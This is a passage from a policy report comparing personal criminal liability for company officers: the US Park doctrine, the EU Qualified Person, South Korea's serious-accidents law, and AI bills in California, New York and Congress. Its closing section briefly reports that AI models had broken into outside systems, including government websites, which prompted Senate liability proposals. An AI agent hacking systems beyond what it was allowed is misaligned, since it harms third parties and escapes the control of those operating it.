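| Synthes, bone cement | Knew of unauthorised trials and their risks | Prison, nine months for one executive |
| Osborn's pharmacy, painkillers of the wrong strength | None alleged, though three patients died | No prison and a small fine |
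| Jensen Farms, contaminated melons | Knew the company had skipped a key cleaning step | Prosecutors recommended probation |
| Indivior, opioid-treatment marketing | Conviction rested on his position | Six months in prison |

Bentivoglio and colleagues are defence lawyers, but their reading is hard to dispute, because prosecutors told the Supreme Court that the DeCosters had gone to prison for their own blameworthy acts. But an executive cannot rely on that restraint. In the Osborn case, prosecutors asked for prison to "send a message" to other officers, without alleging that the owner knew of any problem. The defence lawyers want the Justice Department to publish its standards, warn an officer before charging her and let her appeal to senior staff. Compliance officers have asked the SEC for much the same.

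In *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, Gurney, Shapiro and Mays object more fundamentally to convicting someone who neither knew of an offence nor took part in it. The court in *Park* justified such convictions on the ground that people who volunteer to run a company that can poison the public accept a demanding duty. That seems fair for a $250 fine but much less fair for prison, unless the court also finds that the officer was careless.

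Even a rule that makes executives liable for violations they did not know about can encourage people to avoid keeping records, because knowledge still affects whom prosecutors charge and how judges sentence them. When KV Pharmaceutical found that it had made oversized morphine tablets, its chief executive, Mark Hermelin, allegedly told staff to write less about the problem. Prosecutors used the alleged instruction against him.

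### US policy since 2025

The Trump administration is discouraging prosecutions for crimes that require no guilty knowledge. The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) made it federal policy that strict-liability offences are "generally disfavored" and that prosecutors should focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, then published the factors its staff should weigh before referring a case to prosecutors, starting with the harm caused, according to Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations*. In May 2026, HHS (2026) listed seven strict-liability offences within the FDA's remit and promised to look for alternatives to such prosecutions where appropriate.

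The order does not repeal the doctrine. It covers federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, whereas the ban on adulterated food and drugs is in the Act itself, so prosecutors could argue that the order does not apply to cases like Park's. A later president could also withdraw it. Even so, there will probably be fewer cases. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) predicts a significant fall if officials apply the order as written, and notes that the Justice Department has dissolved the branch that used to coordinate these prosecutions.

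Officers who hide dangers still risk prosecution. In 2025 three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty over the concealment of a fault that made its blood tests understate patients' lead levels. The chief executive received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine. The director of quality and regulatory affairs, whose job was closest to a safety officer's, received a year's probation, half of it at home, and a $600 fine. Daoust and Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, present the case as a sign that the *Park* doctrine is still in use. The case is weak evidence of that, because the charges alleged fraud or false statements.

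A March 2026 case involved an even closer counterpart, the chief regulatory officer of ExThera, which makes an experimental blood filter. Two American cancer patients died after treatment with the filter in Antigua. The officer learned of the deaths and did not report them to the FDA, allegedly to protect a $10 million deal. She agreed to plead guilty to failing to report with intent to defraud or mislead, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Chief Regulatory Officer for ExThera Medical Charged with Concealing Adverse Events*. According to Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026), the focus is shifting from chief executives to the staff directly responsible. The firm notes that regulators often handle reporting failures through warning letters or other civil measures. Prosecution becomes more likely when patients were harmed and someone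 deliberately hid it.

### The EU's Qualified Person

The EU's predecessor created the post of Qualified Person in 1975, a few weeks before the *Park* decision. Every company with a licence to make medicines must have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. The post requires a degree of about four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, covering a set list of topics from analytical chemistry to toxicology. It also requires two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or less for those with a longer degree. A chief executive can do the job only if they meet these requirements.

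The person who releases each batch checks that the factory made and tested it as the law and the medicine's official approval require. She then certifies this in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. A company that imports medicines from outside the EU must usually have them tested again before she certifies them.

The Qualified Person doesn't run every test herself. EU guidance lets her rely on colleagues, contractors and audits, provided she has continuing grounds for trusting them. If she trusted a contract laboratory as Abarca trusted his supplier, she would be failing at the central part of her job. The guidance also lets her release a batch when something unexpected happened during manufacture, provided the medicine still meets its specification, the company has investigated the cause and she has considered the effect on quality.

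She can refuse to release a batch because it cannot legally be sold without her certificate. Management may argue with her or ask her to look again, but a director's signature cannot legally replace hers. US chief compliance officers have no comparable power, and even Anthropic's policy does not settle what happens if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

EU law leaves most personal sanctions to the member states. They must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend her as soon as proceedings against her begin. National criminal law can add further penalties. In Germany, anyone who puts an unsafe medicine on the market can face up to three years in prison, or up to one year for negligence. A Qualified Person's guilt therefore depends on what she did or overlooked, not only on her position.

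#### Pressure, refusals and shortages

There is little good evidence on how often Qualified Persons refuse a batch or are pressured to release one. Regulators publish recalls and serious inspection failures, which are cases where the system broke down. When a Qualified Person holds back a bad batch, the company normally destroys or reworks it, and the public never hears about it. A low number of recalls could mean that Qualified Persons are strict or that modern factories make few mistakes.

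A rejected batch can be worth a lot of money, and a delay can leave patients without treatment, so even a well-meaning manager may press the Qualified Person to sign. The EU's medicines directive gives her no special protection against dismissal. Many small companies use contractors, who can earn income from several clients but are easy for any one of them to replace. A company may also have several Qualified Persons and could ask a more obliging one to sign.

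The training rules limit how many people can do the job, and a company without a Qualified Person cannot release any medicines. When the UK left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, British-made medicines needed a certificate from someone inside the EU, so manufacturers had to find people there. This suddenly raised demand for a scarce qualification, but it is weak evidence about whether personal liability discourages people from training for it.

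The EU seems likely to keep the post. The European Commission's 2023 proposal to rewrite EU medicines law kept it, and the Parliament and member states reached a provisional deal on the reform in December 2025. The proposal also covered treatments that hospitals or small local sites prepare close to the patient, under the supervision of a central site with its own Qualified Person, who would then answer for work at places she rarely visits.

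### Did liability make a supplements executive careful?

Tsetis, the investor who says personal liability made him look beyond the safety checklist, led the supplements company Nutrafol for almost a decade. He writes that he was legally responsible if its products caused harm, that this kept him awake at night, and that it was "a good thing". He also believes customers trusted the company because its leaders were accountable, and that AI companies could earn trust the same way.

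He holds stakes in Anthropic and xAI, so the rule he is asking for would burden people whose success makes him money, which counts in favour of his sincerity. But he may also expect public trust to raise the value of his shares, and large developers could bear the legal costs more easily than new rivals.

Supplements are a better comparison with AI than medicines, because US companies can sell them without the FDA first approving them as safe and effective. The company therefore decided much of the checklist itself, as AI developers do. The Act under which Park was convicted also covers supplements, and in 2015 two senators urged the Justice Department to use his case against supplement executives. Tsetis had a legal reason to worry, although prosecution was very unlikely.

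But the DeCosters and Hermelin worked under the same Act and it did not make them careful, so fear of liability is not enough for everyone. Careful executives rarely appear in court records, so the cases cannot show how many people the law made more careful. Tsetis might also have been careful without the Act, since a supplement that harmed its customers would have ruined his business.

His proposal also doesn't match his explanation of why liability works. He worried about unknown risks because the law could hold him responsible for them. But for AI, he would mainly punish knowing misconduct. An executive under that rule has much less reason to look beyond the checklist, because she can't knowingly take a risk she never discovers. Only the consequences he suggests for underfunding a safety team would apply to her. To get the effect he describes, a law would need to impose something like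 the duty in *Park* to look for problems, while protecting an officer who looked properly from liability for what she missed.

### What a release signature for an AI model would need

A Qualified Person certifies that each batch of a medicine matches a specification. A regulator has already approved that specification and decided, after clinical trials, that the medicine is safe. A new frontier model is more like a new medicine than a new batch, so asking a safety officer to sign for its safety would give the officer the regulator's job as well.

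The signature would suit later decisions better. After an outside body had assessed a model, the developer would keep changing it through further training, new tools or looser filters. An officer could certify that the version on sale was the one the testers examined, or that any differences were within agreed limits, and that the safeguards covered by the assessment were switched on. These checks would be routine, but they would catch real mistakes.

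Even then, the officer would need agreed tests, with pass marks that the developer could not change alone. A safety framework is a poor substitute for an official specification because the company writes it and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A government institute or standards body could set the tests and update them every few months. The officer would also need a rule for imperfect results, like the one for unexpected problems in a factory. Without one, she would have to block a release over a test that finished a day late, or get used to ignoring small breaches.

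A false signature would then be fairly easy to prosecute. Executives of the Peanut Corporation of America issued certificates that its products were safe when nobody had tested them or tests had found contamination. Nine people died in the resulting salmonella outbreak. Bentivoglio and colleagues note that prosecutors did not need the *Park* doctrine, because a jury convicted the executives of several felonies.

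The second requirement, a professional qualification, would take longer. The medicines industry already had university courses and licensed factories where people could gain experience. AI safety has no settled body of knowledge to examine candidates on, and a test written today could be out of date before the first candidates passed. A licence could at first require supervised experience of testing models, perhaps partly at an outside evaluator, and adherence to an ethical code. Its main initial value would be that someone other than the employer could take it away. Safety officers would also find it harder to change jobs than Qualified Persons, who can look for work at many other manufacturers if they fall out with one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and none of them might be eager to hire an officer known for refusing releases.

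The third requirement is a veto that management cannot override. A law could copy the EU's method and ban the release of an uncertified model. It should also close the gaps in that method by requiring the company to report every refusal to a regulator, disclose it to any other officer it asks to sign, and justify dismissing an officer who has recently refused. The ban would also have to cover use inside the company. A batch of medicine can wait in a warehouse without hurting anyone, but a developer's staff may use a new model for weeks before its release, and it could be stolen in that time.

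A safety officer's veto would not stop a chief executive from setting a launch date that left no time for tests, or from hiring too few testers. The American doctrine is more useful here than the European one. Under the test in *Park*, the safety officer's signature would not relieve the chief executive of responsibility, because he had the power to prevent those problems.

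## South Korea's workplace deaths law and the chief safety officer

In South Korea, the head of a company can go to prison if a worker dies because the company did not manage safety properly. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, also allows a separate executive in charge of safety to be held responsible. Many large companies appointed a chief safety officer, partly in the hope that prosecutors would charge this person instead of the chief executive. AI developers might appoint safety officers for the same reason if a law let them choose who is responsible for safety.

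South Korea's older workplace safety law mostly held site managers liable. In December 2018 a 24-year-old contract worker, Kim Yong-gyun, died in a conveyor at a power station. The courts later acquitted the head of the company that owned the station. Kim's death helped campaigners persuade parliament to pass a law aimed at top executives.

### What the Act punishes

The responsible person has four duties, according to KLRI's *SERIOUS ACCIDENTS PUNISHMENT ACT* (2021), an English translation by a state research institute:

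- to set up and run a safety management system, with the staff and budget needed to prevent accidents
- to make sure that an accident does not happen again
- to obey government orders to correct a problem
- to take the management steps needed to comply with other safety laws.

A decree divides the first duty into nine requirements, including a procedure for finding and fixing hazards, a safety budget and an emergency manual. The duties also cover contractors' workers if the company controls their workplace.

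If neglect of these duties leads to a death, the responsible person faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. For serious injuries or illness, the maximum is seven years in prison or a fine of 100 million won. The company can also be fined up to 5 billion won unless it took proper care. If the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent, the company can be liable for damages of up to five times the harm.

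To convict someone, prosecutors must show which duty the person neglected and that the neglect led to the death. This test is closest to Britain's reasonable-steps standard, whereas US medicines law comes nearer to liability without fault. But South Korea can imprison someone for a failure similar to the one that cost Abarca a few weeks' pay.

The Act defines the responsible person as whoever represents the business and has general control over it, "or" a person who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". This wording leaves unclear whether the second person is responsible instead of the first or as well as the first.

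### The chief safety officer as a shield

Companies prepared for the Act by appointing chief safety officers to protect their chief executives from punishment, according to Asiae's *Both CEO and CSO Can Be Indicted*. The carmaker Kia created the post of chief safety and environmental officer, according to Asiae's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement*. Asiae also reported that the steelmaker POSCO put its head of safety and environment on the board.

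There seems to be no overall count of these appointments, and no figures on the officers' budgets or powers. This is a serious gap because a chief safety officer who can halt a production line may save lives even if the company hired her to protect her boss, while one with little power and few staff probably won't.

In November 2021 the Ministry of Employment and Labor announced that naming a safety representative would not exempt the chief executive from liability, according to Asiae's *Presentation of 9 Mandatory Requirements*. An official added that a head of safety would be hard to punish if she held only a staff-level post, and that she should at least be appointed by the board. Companies that wanted the officer to shield the chief executive therefore had to give her a senior rank.

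An official of the Korea Employers Federation concluded instead from the word "or" that prosecutors might charge both executives, or decide that the safety officer did not qualify under the law. He said companies therefore no longer needed to expand safety officers' authority by making them directors (quoted in Asiae). The federation lobbies for employers, but he had a point, because a chief executive who expects to face charges anyway has less reason to give up power.

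In January 2023 a business chamber studied investigations from the law's first year and found that the authorities actively pursued chief executives even at companies with a chief safety officer. It warned that investigators saw appointing one as an attempt to protect the chief executive, according to Asiae's *KCCI Proposes Step-by-Step Response Measures for Major Industrial Accidents*.

### Whom prosecutors charged

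Prosecutors looked for the person with real authority over safety budgets and staff. Asiae reported that in practice they charged chief executives rather than chief safety officers.

The best-known exception is the oil refiner S-Oil. An explosion at its Ulsan refinery killed a contractor's worker in May 2022. Prosecutors decided the following year that the chief executive had delegated safety so fully that the chief safety officer was the responsible person. They then cleared the officer too, because he had fulfilled the Act's duties. This could be a loophole, but it could also be the right result, because if the officer had real control and did the job properly, nobody at the top had committed this offence.

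#### The Yangju quarry

Two days after the Act took effect, a quarry collapse in Yangju killed three workers. Prosecutors charged the chairman of the Sampyo group under the new Act. They charged the chief executive and five others only under the older safety law, according to Shin & Kim's *Group Chairman of a Quarry Company Indicted as the "Responsible Managing Officer"* (2023).

A court acquitted Sampyo's chairman in February 2026, and attention turned to how the judges had defined the responsible person (김, 2026, *같은 중처법, 다른 결론…삼표 무죄·아리셀 중형 갈라놓은 '경영책임자' 기준*). The appeal is due to begin in December (이데일리, 2026, *'중처법 1호 사고' 정도원 삼표 회장, 2심 내달 시작…1심 무죄*). A vague definition can lead prosecutors to charge the wrong person, and if this acquittal stands, there may be no individual left to convict under the Act for the three deaths.

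#### The Aricell fire

In June 2024 lithium batteries exploded at a factory owned by the manufacturer Aricell, and the fire killed 23 workers, 17 of them Chinese. In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences of four years for the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and seven years for his son, Park Joong-un, a senior executive, according to *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026). The trial court had given each man 15 years, but an appeal court reduced the sentences after overturning some of the charges and taking account of settlements with the families.

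In this ruling, the Supreme Court explained for the first time how to tell the two kinds of responsible person apart, as 최 (2026) reported in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*. The head of the business is whoever runs it and has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, whatever their title. A safety officer counts as a responsible person only if the head has delegated comparable authority over all safety work to her, and she makes the final decisions within her allotted staff and budget. Judges should consider how far the head still instructs her, supervises her and approves her decisions. Even if the officer passes this test, the head remains responsible for anything she cannot decide alone.

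Nobody at Aricell passed the test, so the chief executive was the responsible person. His defence cited the company's rules and its plan for assessing risks. The judges rejected this because the rules did not specifically address lithium's tendency to explode and the company had carried out no assessments since 2023. Aricell had already had three battery explosions between November 2021 and March 2022, and another battery caught fire two days before the disaster. Prosecutors found that the company then moved other batteries made in the same period into the workshop and piled them up there.

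According to 신 (2026) in *위반은 했으나 처벌은 없다?*, an article by the victims' lawyer, the son was Aricell's safety and health manager, a post under the older law. The courts convicted him of professional negligence, not of an offence under the new Act. He was also the company's general manager, so he was far more than an adviser. Still, he received a longer sentence than his boss, whom the Act was intended to reach.

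#### A chief executive who escaped

At an air cargo company in Incheon, a wheel fatally crushed a worker who was repairing a towing vehicle. A court acquitted the chief executive under the Act but gave the safety and health manager and a team leader suspended sentences under other laws, according to 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026).

No chief safety officer seems to have been convicted yet as the Act's responsible person. This is limited comfort for people in safety jobs because an older law on negligence can still apply to them, as the convictions at Aricell and in Incheon show.

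### Many convictions, few prison terms

By June 2026, trial courts had ruled on 228 defendants, including companies, according to 장 (2026) in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*. The courts sentenced 107 people to prison but suspended 98 of those sentences, leaving nine people to serve time. They acquitted 16 defendants and fined 75, presumably mostly companies. Only five of the 16 district courts that heard these cases had sent anyone to prison.

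In cases that had finished all their appeals, 77 of 85 managers received suspended sentences and three had to go to prison. Their companies paid an average fine of 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum. In one of the harshest early cases, a court fined the company Samgang S&C 2 billion won, according to Asiae's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*.

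Repeated deaths do not always lead to prison. Five workers died at a SeAH Besteel plant in Gunsan after the Act came into force. 김 (2026) reported in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* that in November 2026 a court gave the former chief executive and the former plant manager two-year prison sentences, suspended for three years. That is lenient for five deaths, but a suspended sentence is still a criminal conviction and a heavier penalty than the UK's bank regulators can impose.

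The National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, examined all 1,252 cases under the Act in August 2025. Investigators had not finished 917 of them (73%). Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants, more than three times the rate in criminal cases generally, according to Asiae's *Director Lee*. The high acquittal rate suggests that the duties are hard to apply or that prosecutors chose weak cases. The delays may weaken deterrence more than the acquittals do, because executives have little reason to fear a verdict that may come years after the accident or never.

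A panel of the Supreme Court has considered guidelines that would raise the normal sentence for a death to between 18 months and four years, with up to 15 years in the worst cases. It has not set a date for adopting them.

### Did fewer workers die?

The Act's staggered start provides a rough comparison. It applied to workplaces with at least 50 staff from January 2022 and to those with 5 to 49 from January 2024. Workplaces with fewer than five are exempt. If the threat of prison quickly made bosses more careful, deaths should have fallen first at the larger workplaces. The Ministry of Employment and Labor's counts of deaths in the accidents it investigates do not show this:

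| Year | Deaths at workplaces with under 50 staff | Deaths at workplaces with 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 435 | 248 |
| 2022 | 388 | 256 |
| 2023 | 354 | 244 |
| 2024 | 339 | 250 |

For construction, the dividing line is a project worth 5 billion won.

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by 19% at the smaller workplaces, which the Act did not yet cover, and by less than 2% at the larger workplaces it covered. The National Assembly Research Service similarly found that deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 staff.

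This does not prove that the Act failed. Small employers may have improved safety early because they knew the law was coming, and the table does not adjust for employment or construction activity. Chance alone could also move a yearly figure of 250 up or down by about 30, which is enough to hide a modest benefit but less likely to hide a large one. No study with a proper comparison group seems to have settled whether the Act worked.

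Deaths did fall sharply in 2026. The ministry counted 366 in the first nine months, 91 fewer than a year earlier and the lowest total since the series began in 2022, according to 뉴스토마토's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026). Construction deaths fell by 60, while manufacturing deaths rose by 13 after two large accidents. The government had stepped up inspections, which are a more likely cause of the overall fall than an Act already in its fifth year. Inspections may also have strengthened the Act's effect, since executives have more reason to fear it when an inspector is likely to visit.

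### Safety budgets and legal bills

Supporters of the Act can point out that safety budgets have grown faster than research budgets, according to 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026), and that some safety chiefs now sit on company boards. Critics can cite the same article's report that many companies had long spent more on legal defence and compensation after accidents than on preventing them. The nine requirements also suit lawyers, because a company can answer most of them with a document. Large companies hired major law firms to help them comply, while smaller ones struggled to pay for safety improvements or find qualified staff.

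민주노동연구원 (2025), a trade union research institute, surveyed safety staff from both unions and management about the Act's effects, mainly whether companies had built safety systems and changed how they were organised. This information is useful, but having a safety system doesn't by itself show that workers are protected, since Aricell also had written procedures.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that personal liability for top executives gets their attention and changes how companies spend money. There is little evidence that the Act prevented many deaths at large companies in its first three years. The complaint about paperwork is plausible but no better supported by data. The Research Service blames slow investigations and light sentences for the disappointing results. If it is right, the Act has never been properly tested, and quicker verdicts would be a better first remedy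 than longer maximum sentences.

### Letting an AI developer choose whom to name

South Korea's Act would probably not apply to a developer whose chatbot contributed to someone's death. It has a chapter on deaths among the public from defective products, but it defines a product as movable property, which an online service probably isn't. The Supreme Court's test for safety officers would be more useful to a country writing a new law.

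Under that test, OpenAI's head of preparedness would not be the responsible person for a release, because the chief executive or his delegate makes that decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be a harder case because he approves releases, but the chief executive approves them too and so would probably stay responsible. A court would also ask who actually decides how many testers the company hires and when it launches a model, even if the company had named someone else on a government form.

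The Korean test also gives a chief executive a reason to offer a safety officer authority, because only a genuine delegation can protect him from liability. The officer could use this to bargain, refusing to accept liability until she had her own budget and the right to stop a release. Compliance officers covered by FINRA's distinction between advising and supervising have a reason to turn authority down.

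A chief executive could still give real authority to someone who would never use it against the chief executive. Aricell's safety and health manager was the chief executive's son. An AI developer could choose a loyal deputy who wanted every model to ship on time. A rule that let the company choose would need an outside check on the person's competence and independence, like the approval British regulators require for senior bankers.

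South Korean companies appointed chief safety officers almost five years before the Supreme Court explained the legal effect of those appointments. An AI law could avoid that delay by including the legal test in the statute. It could let a developer make a named safety officer responsible for running tests and reporting the results, while the chief executive remains responsible for the safety budget, the launch date and any decision to overrule the officer. It should also replace the "or" in the Korean law with "and", so that each is liable for their own decisions and neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

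## Laws and bills on responsibility at AI developers

The frontier AI laws that California and New York have passed penalise developers, not the people who run them. Neither law divides responsibility between a chief executive and a safety officer, or requires either of them to sign anything. California came closest in 2024 with a bill that would have required a senior executive to swear every year that the company was following the rules.

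### The sworn certificate in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The June 2024 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to send a new state office a yearly certificate of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The executive would have signed under penalty of perjury and could have gone to prison for up to four years for knowingly lying about a material fact.

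The certificate had to describe any hazardous capabilities the model had or might reasonably have, the results of tests for them, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. Because the certificate had to include that risk, an executive who listed her doubts would have been safer than one who left them out, which is the incentive a disclosure rule should create.

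But the signer also had to swear that the company had complied with every duty in the section, including the duty not to release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use it to cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. Honest experts could disagree about whether a risk was unreasonable, and a prosecutor would have had to prove that the signer did not believe what she wrote.

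The bill also required developers to designate "senior personnel" to ensure staff followed the safety protocol. They would have been the closest equivalent to safety officers, but the bill did not require them to sign anything and set no penalty for them. It put the personal risk on the executive in charge of the technology or someone more senior. Civil penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. For the smallest models covered, that meant about $10 million and $30 million.

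*SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and noted that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. It listed the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. In a public letter, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned that under the bill's perjury clause developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how other people would misuse their software.

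Wiener replied that this was false, and he was right about the law, because an honest mistake is not perjury. The bill also posed little risk to the start-ups, because it covered only models costing over $100 million. Their letter makes more sense as a complaint about uncertainty, since a founder who swears to a judgement about risk cannot be sure how a prosecutor will interpret it after a disaster.

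In August 2024, while the bill was still in the legislature, Wiener removed the perjury clause and its threat of prison, leaving civil penalties in its place. A senior executive would still have had to sign a yearly statement, now addressed to the state's attorney general. Wiener also dropped the proposed state office and asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. His veto is therefore poor evidence that requiring executives to sign such statements is politically impossible.

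### State laws that fine only the company

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a "very light-touch approach". Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits. The law doesn't require anyone to sign the framework, and a developer only has to describe the "internal governance practices" that put it into effect.

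New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar and, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also give the state three contacts, but the contacts' job is to receive the government's questions, so a company could name three of its lawyers.

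One clause in New York's Act could be read to cover individuals, but a court would probably apply it only to companies. The clause penalises "any person" who operates a large model without filing this disclosure or who puts false information in it, and the Act defines a person to include an individual. But the penalty is $1,000 for each day "the entity" fails to file or correct the form. Even if the clause did cover individuals, that amount would deter very few executives.

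The penalties for companies are also small. California's maximum is less than twice the annual salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. The embarrassment of a lawsuit is more likely than the penalty to affect how a developer behaves day to day.

#### False statements and good faith

Both states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both laws excuse a company's good-faith statement if it was "reasonable under the circumstances".

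That defence requires the company to have acted both in good faith and reasonably. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed to help with a biological weapon, but an analyst had copied the wrong results into the report. If two colleagues had checked the figures and missed the error, the company probably has a defence. If nobody had checked them, the company acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. California and New York therefore hold the company to something close to the reasonable-steps standard. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, punishes an executive for signing false accounts only if she knew they were false.

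Neither law imposes a fine on a safety officer who writes the report, which leaves discipline to her employer. The employer could also press her to leave out an awkward result, and only the employer would be fined if the omission came to light.

Whistleblower protection partly addresses that pressure, but the two states differ on it. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which would include most safety officers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The final amendments to SB 53 removed protection for contractors, whereas the June 2024 text of SB 1047 had covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower clause, so a safety officer there would have to rely on general employment law.

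### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would replace much of this with federal rules. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five colleagues from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers more duties as they earned and spent more. The rules for the largest tier would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

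The bill requires outside assessors to sign or certify their findings, but it does not require any executive at a developer to certify anything. An independent auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its framework, and the lead auditor signs the results. For the largest developers, a private verifier licensed by the government also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months, and the person leading the assessment certifies that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

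The yearly audit could still do a lot to protect a safety officer, because the auditor must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. This means an outsider would have to examine whether the officer had real power, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the findings. Compliance officers at US financial firms have no such protection. The protection would be stronger if the bill also set minimum powers for the officer.

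A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a reason to put warnings in writing, and a law on safety officers could use almost the same wording. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

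#### Weaker rules on careless statements

Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. A false report that stayed online for a 30-day month could cost a developer up to $30 million if a court treated the violation as continuing.

The bill is more lenient about honest mistakes, though. Its main rule on false statements covers only the report that accompanies a new model, and applies only if the developer "knowingly" made an inaccurate statement or gave a false impression. The company with the miscopied test results would break no federal rule, even if nobody had checked them. The largest developers would face a stricter rule for reports that respond to their verifier. A material misrepresentation or omission would be enough to break that rule.

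The federal bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A state probably could not revive SB 1047's certificate, because that was a disclosure to the state about a developer's safety practices. The bill might not affect Florida's suit against Altman, since it preserves state laws that apply to everyone.

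The bill has no whistleblower protection. An employee could report a serious incident confidentially through a channel open to the public, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it. California's whistleblower protection might not survive, because a court could treat it as part of the disclosure rules that the bill would displace.

#### Ten years in prison for defying an order

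Executives do face a personal risk in one situation, when they break an order from the commerce secretary that binds them. The civil penalty, which applies to anyone bound by the order, can reach $10 million a day. The secretary can order a developer to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.

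The criminal clause applies to "a person" who wilfully violates an order, or who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The clause almost certainly covers individuals. The bill does not define "person", but under the general federal rule the word includes individuals as well as companies. The bill also defines a developer as an "entity" but uses "person" in this clause, and "directs" naturally describes what a manager does.

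Suppose the secretary orders a developer to stop using a model internally, and the chief executive tells the research team to finish one more experiment. The chief executive has directed a violation, and a researcher who knowingly runs the experiment has committed one. If the safety officer approves the experiment, a prosecutor could charge her too. If she hears about it and says nothing, the clause probably does not cover her, because she has not directed or procured the violation.

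This is a fairer use of criminal law than most of the alternatives. The order must identify the model, describe the dangerous conduct and state the restrictions, so nobody has to guess what a competent safety officer would do. Its main weakness is that the developer can rarely challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary has issued a final one, although it can ask the secretary for a hearing. The bill also prevents anyone from disputing the validity of a final order in enforcement proceedings. That seems to include criminal trials, in which case an executive could go to prison for defying an invalid order.

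The clause also covers very little of a safety officer's work. As long as no order was in force, she could skip tests, ignore her engineers and mislead the board without risking prison under the bill. The clause would mainly affect the few people who decide whether to obey the government in an emergency.

### The senators' push on rogue agents

In the autumn of 2026, the Senate debate moved from disclosure to hacking, after AI companies revealed that their models had broken into outside systems, including government websites. Republican senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on the attacks on 30 September. Several senators there pressed for civil and criminal liability for those who make and use advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to attend, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability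 for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. It would make operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage, and developers liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

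Frontier developers routinely test their models for hacking ability, so the knowledge requirement would rarely protect them. Skipping the tests would not protect a developer either, because the requirement also covers what it should have known. The offences in the Uber case, by contrast, applied only to someone who knew about the hack. In practice, liability would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

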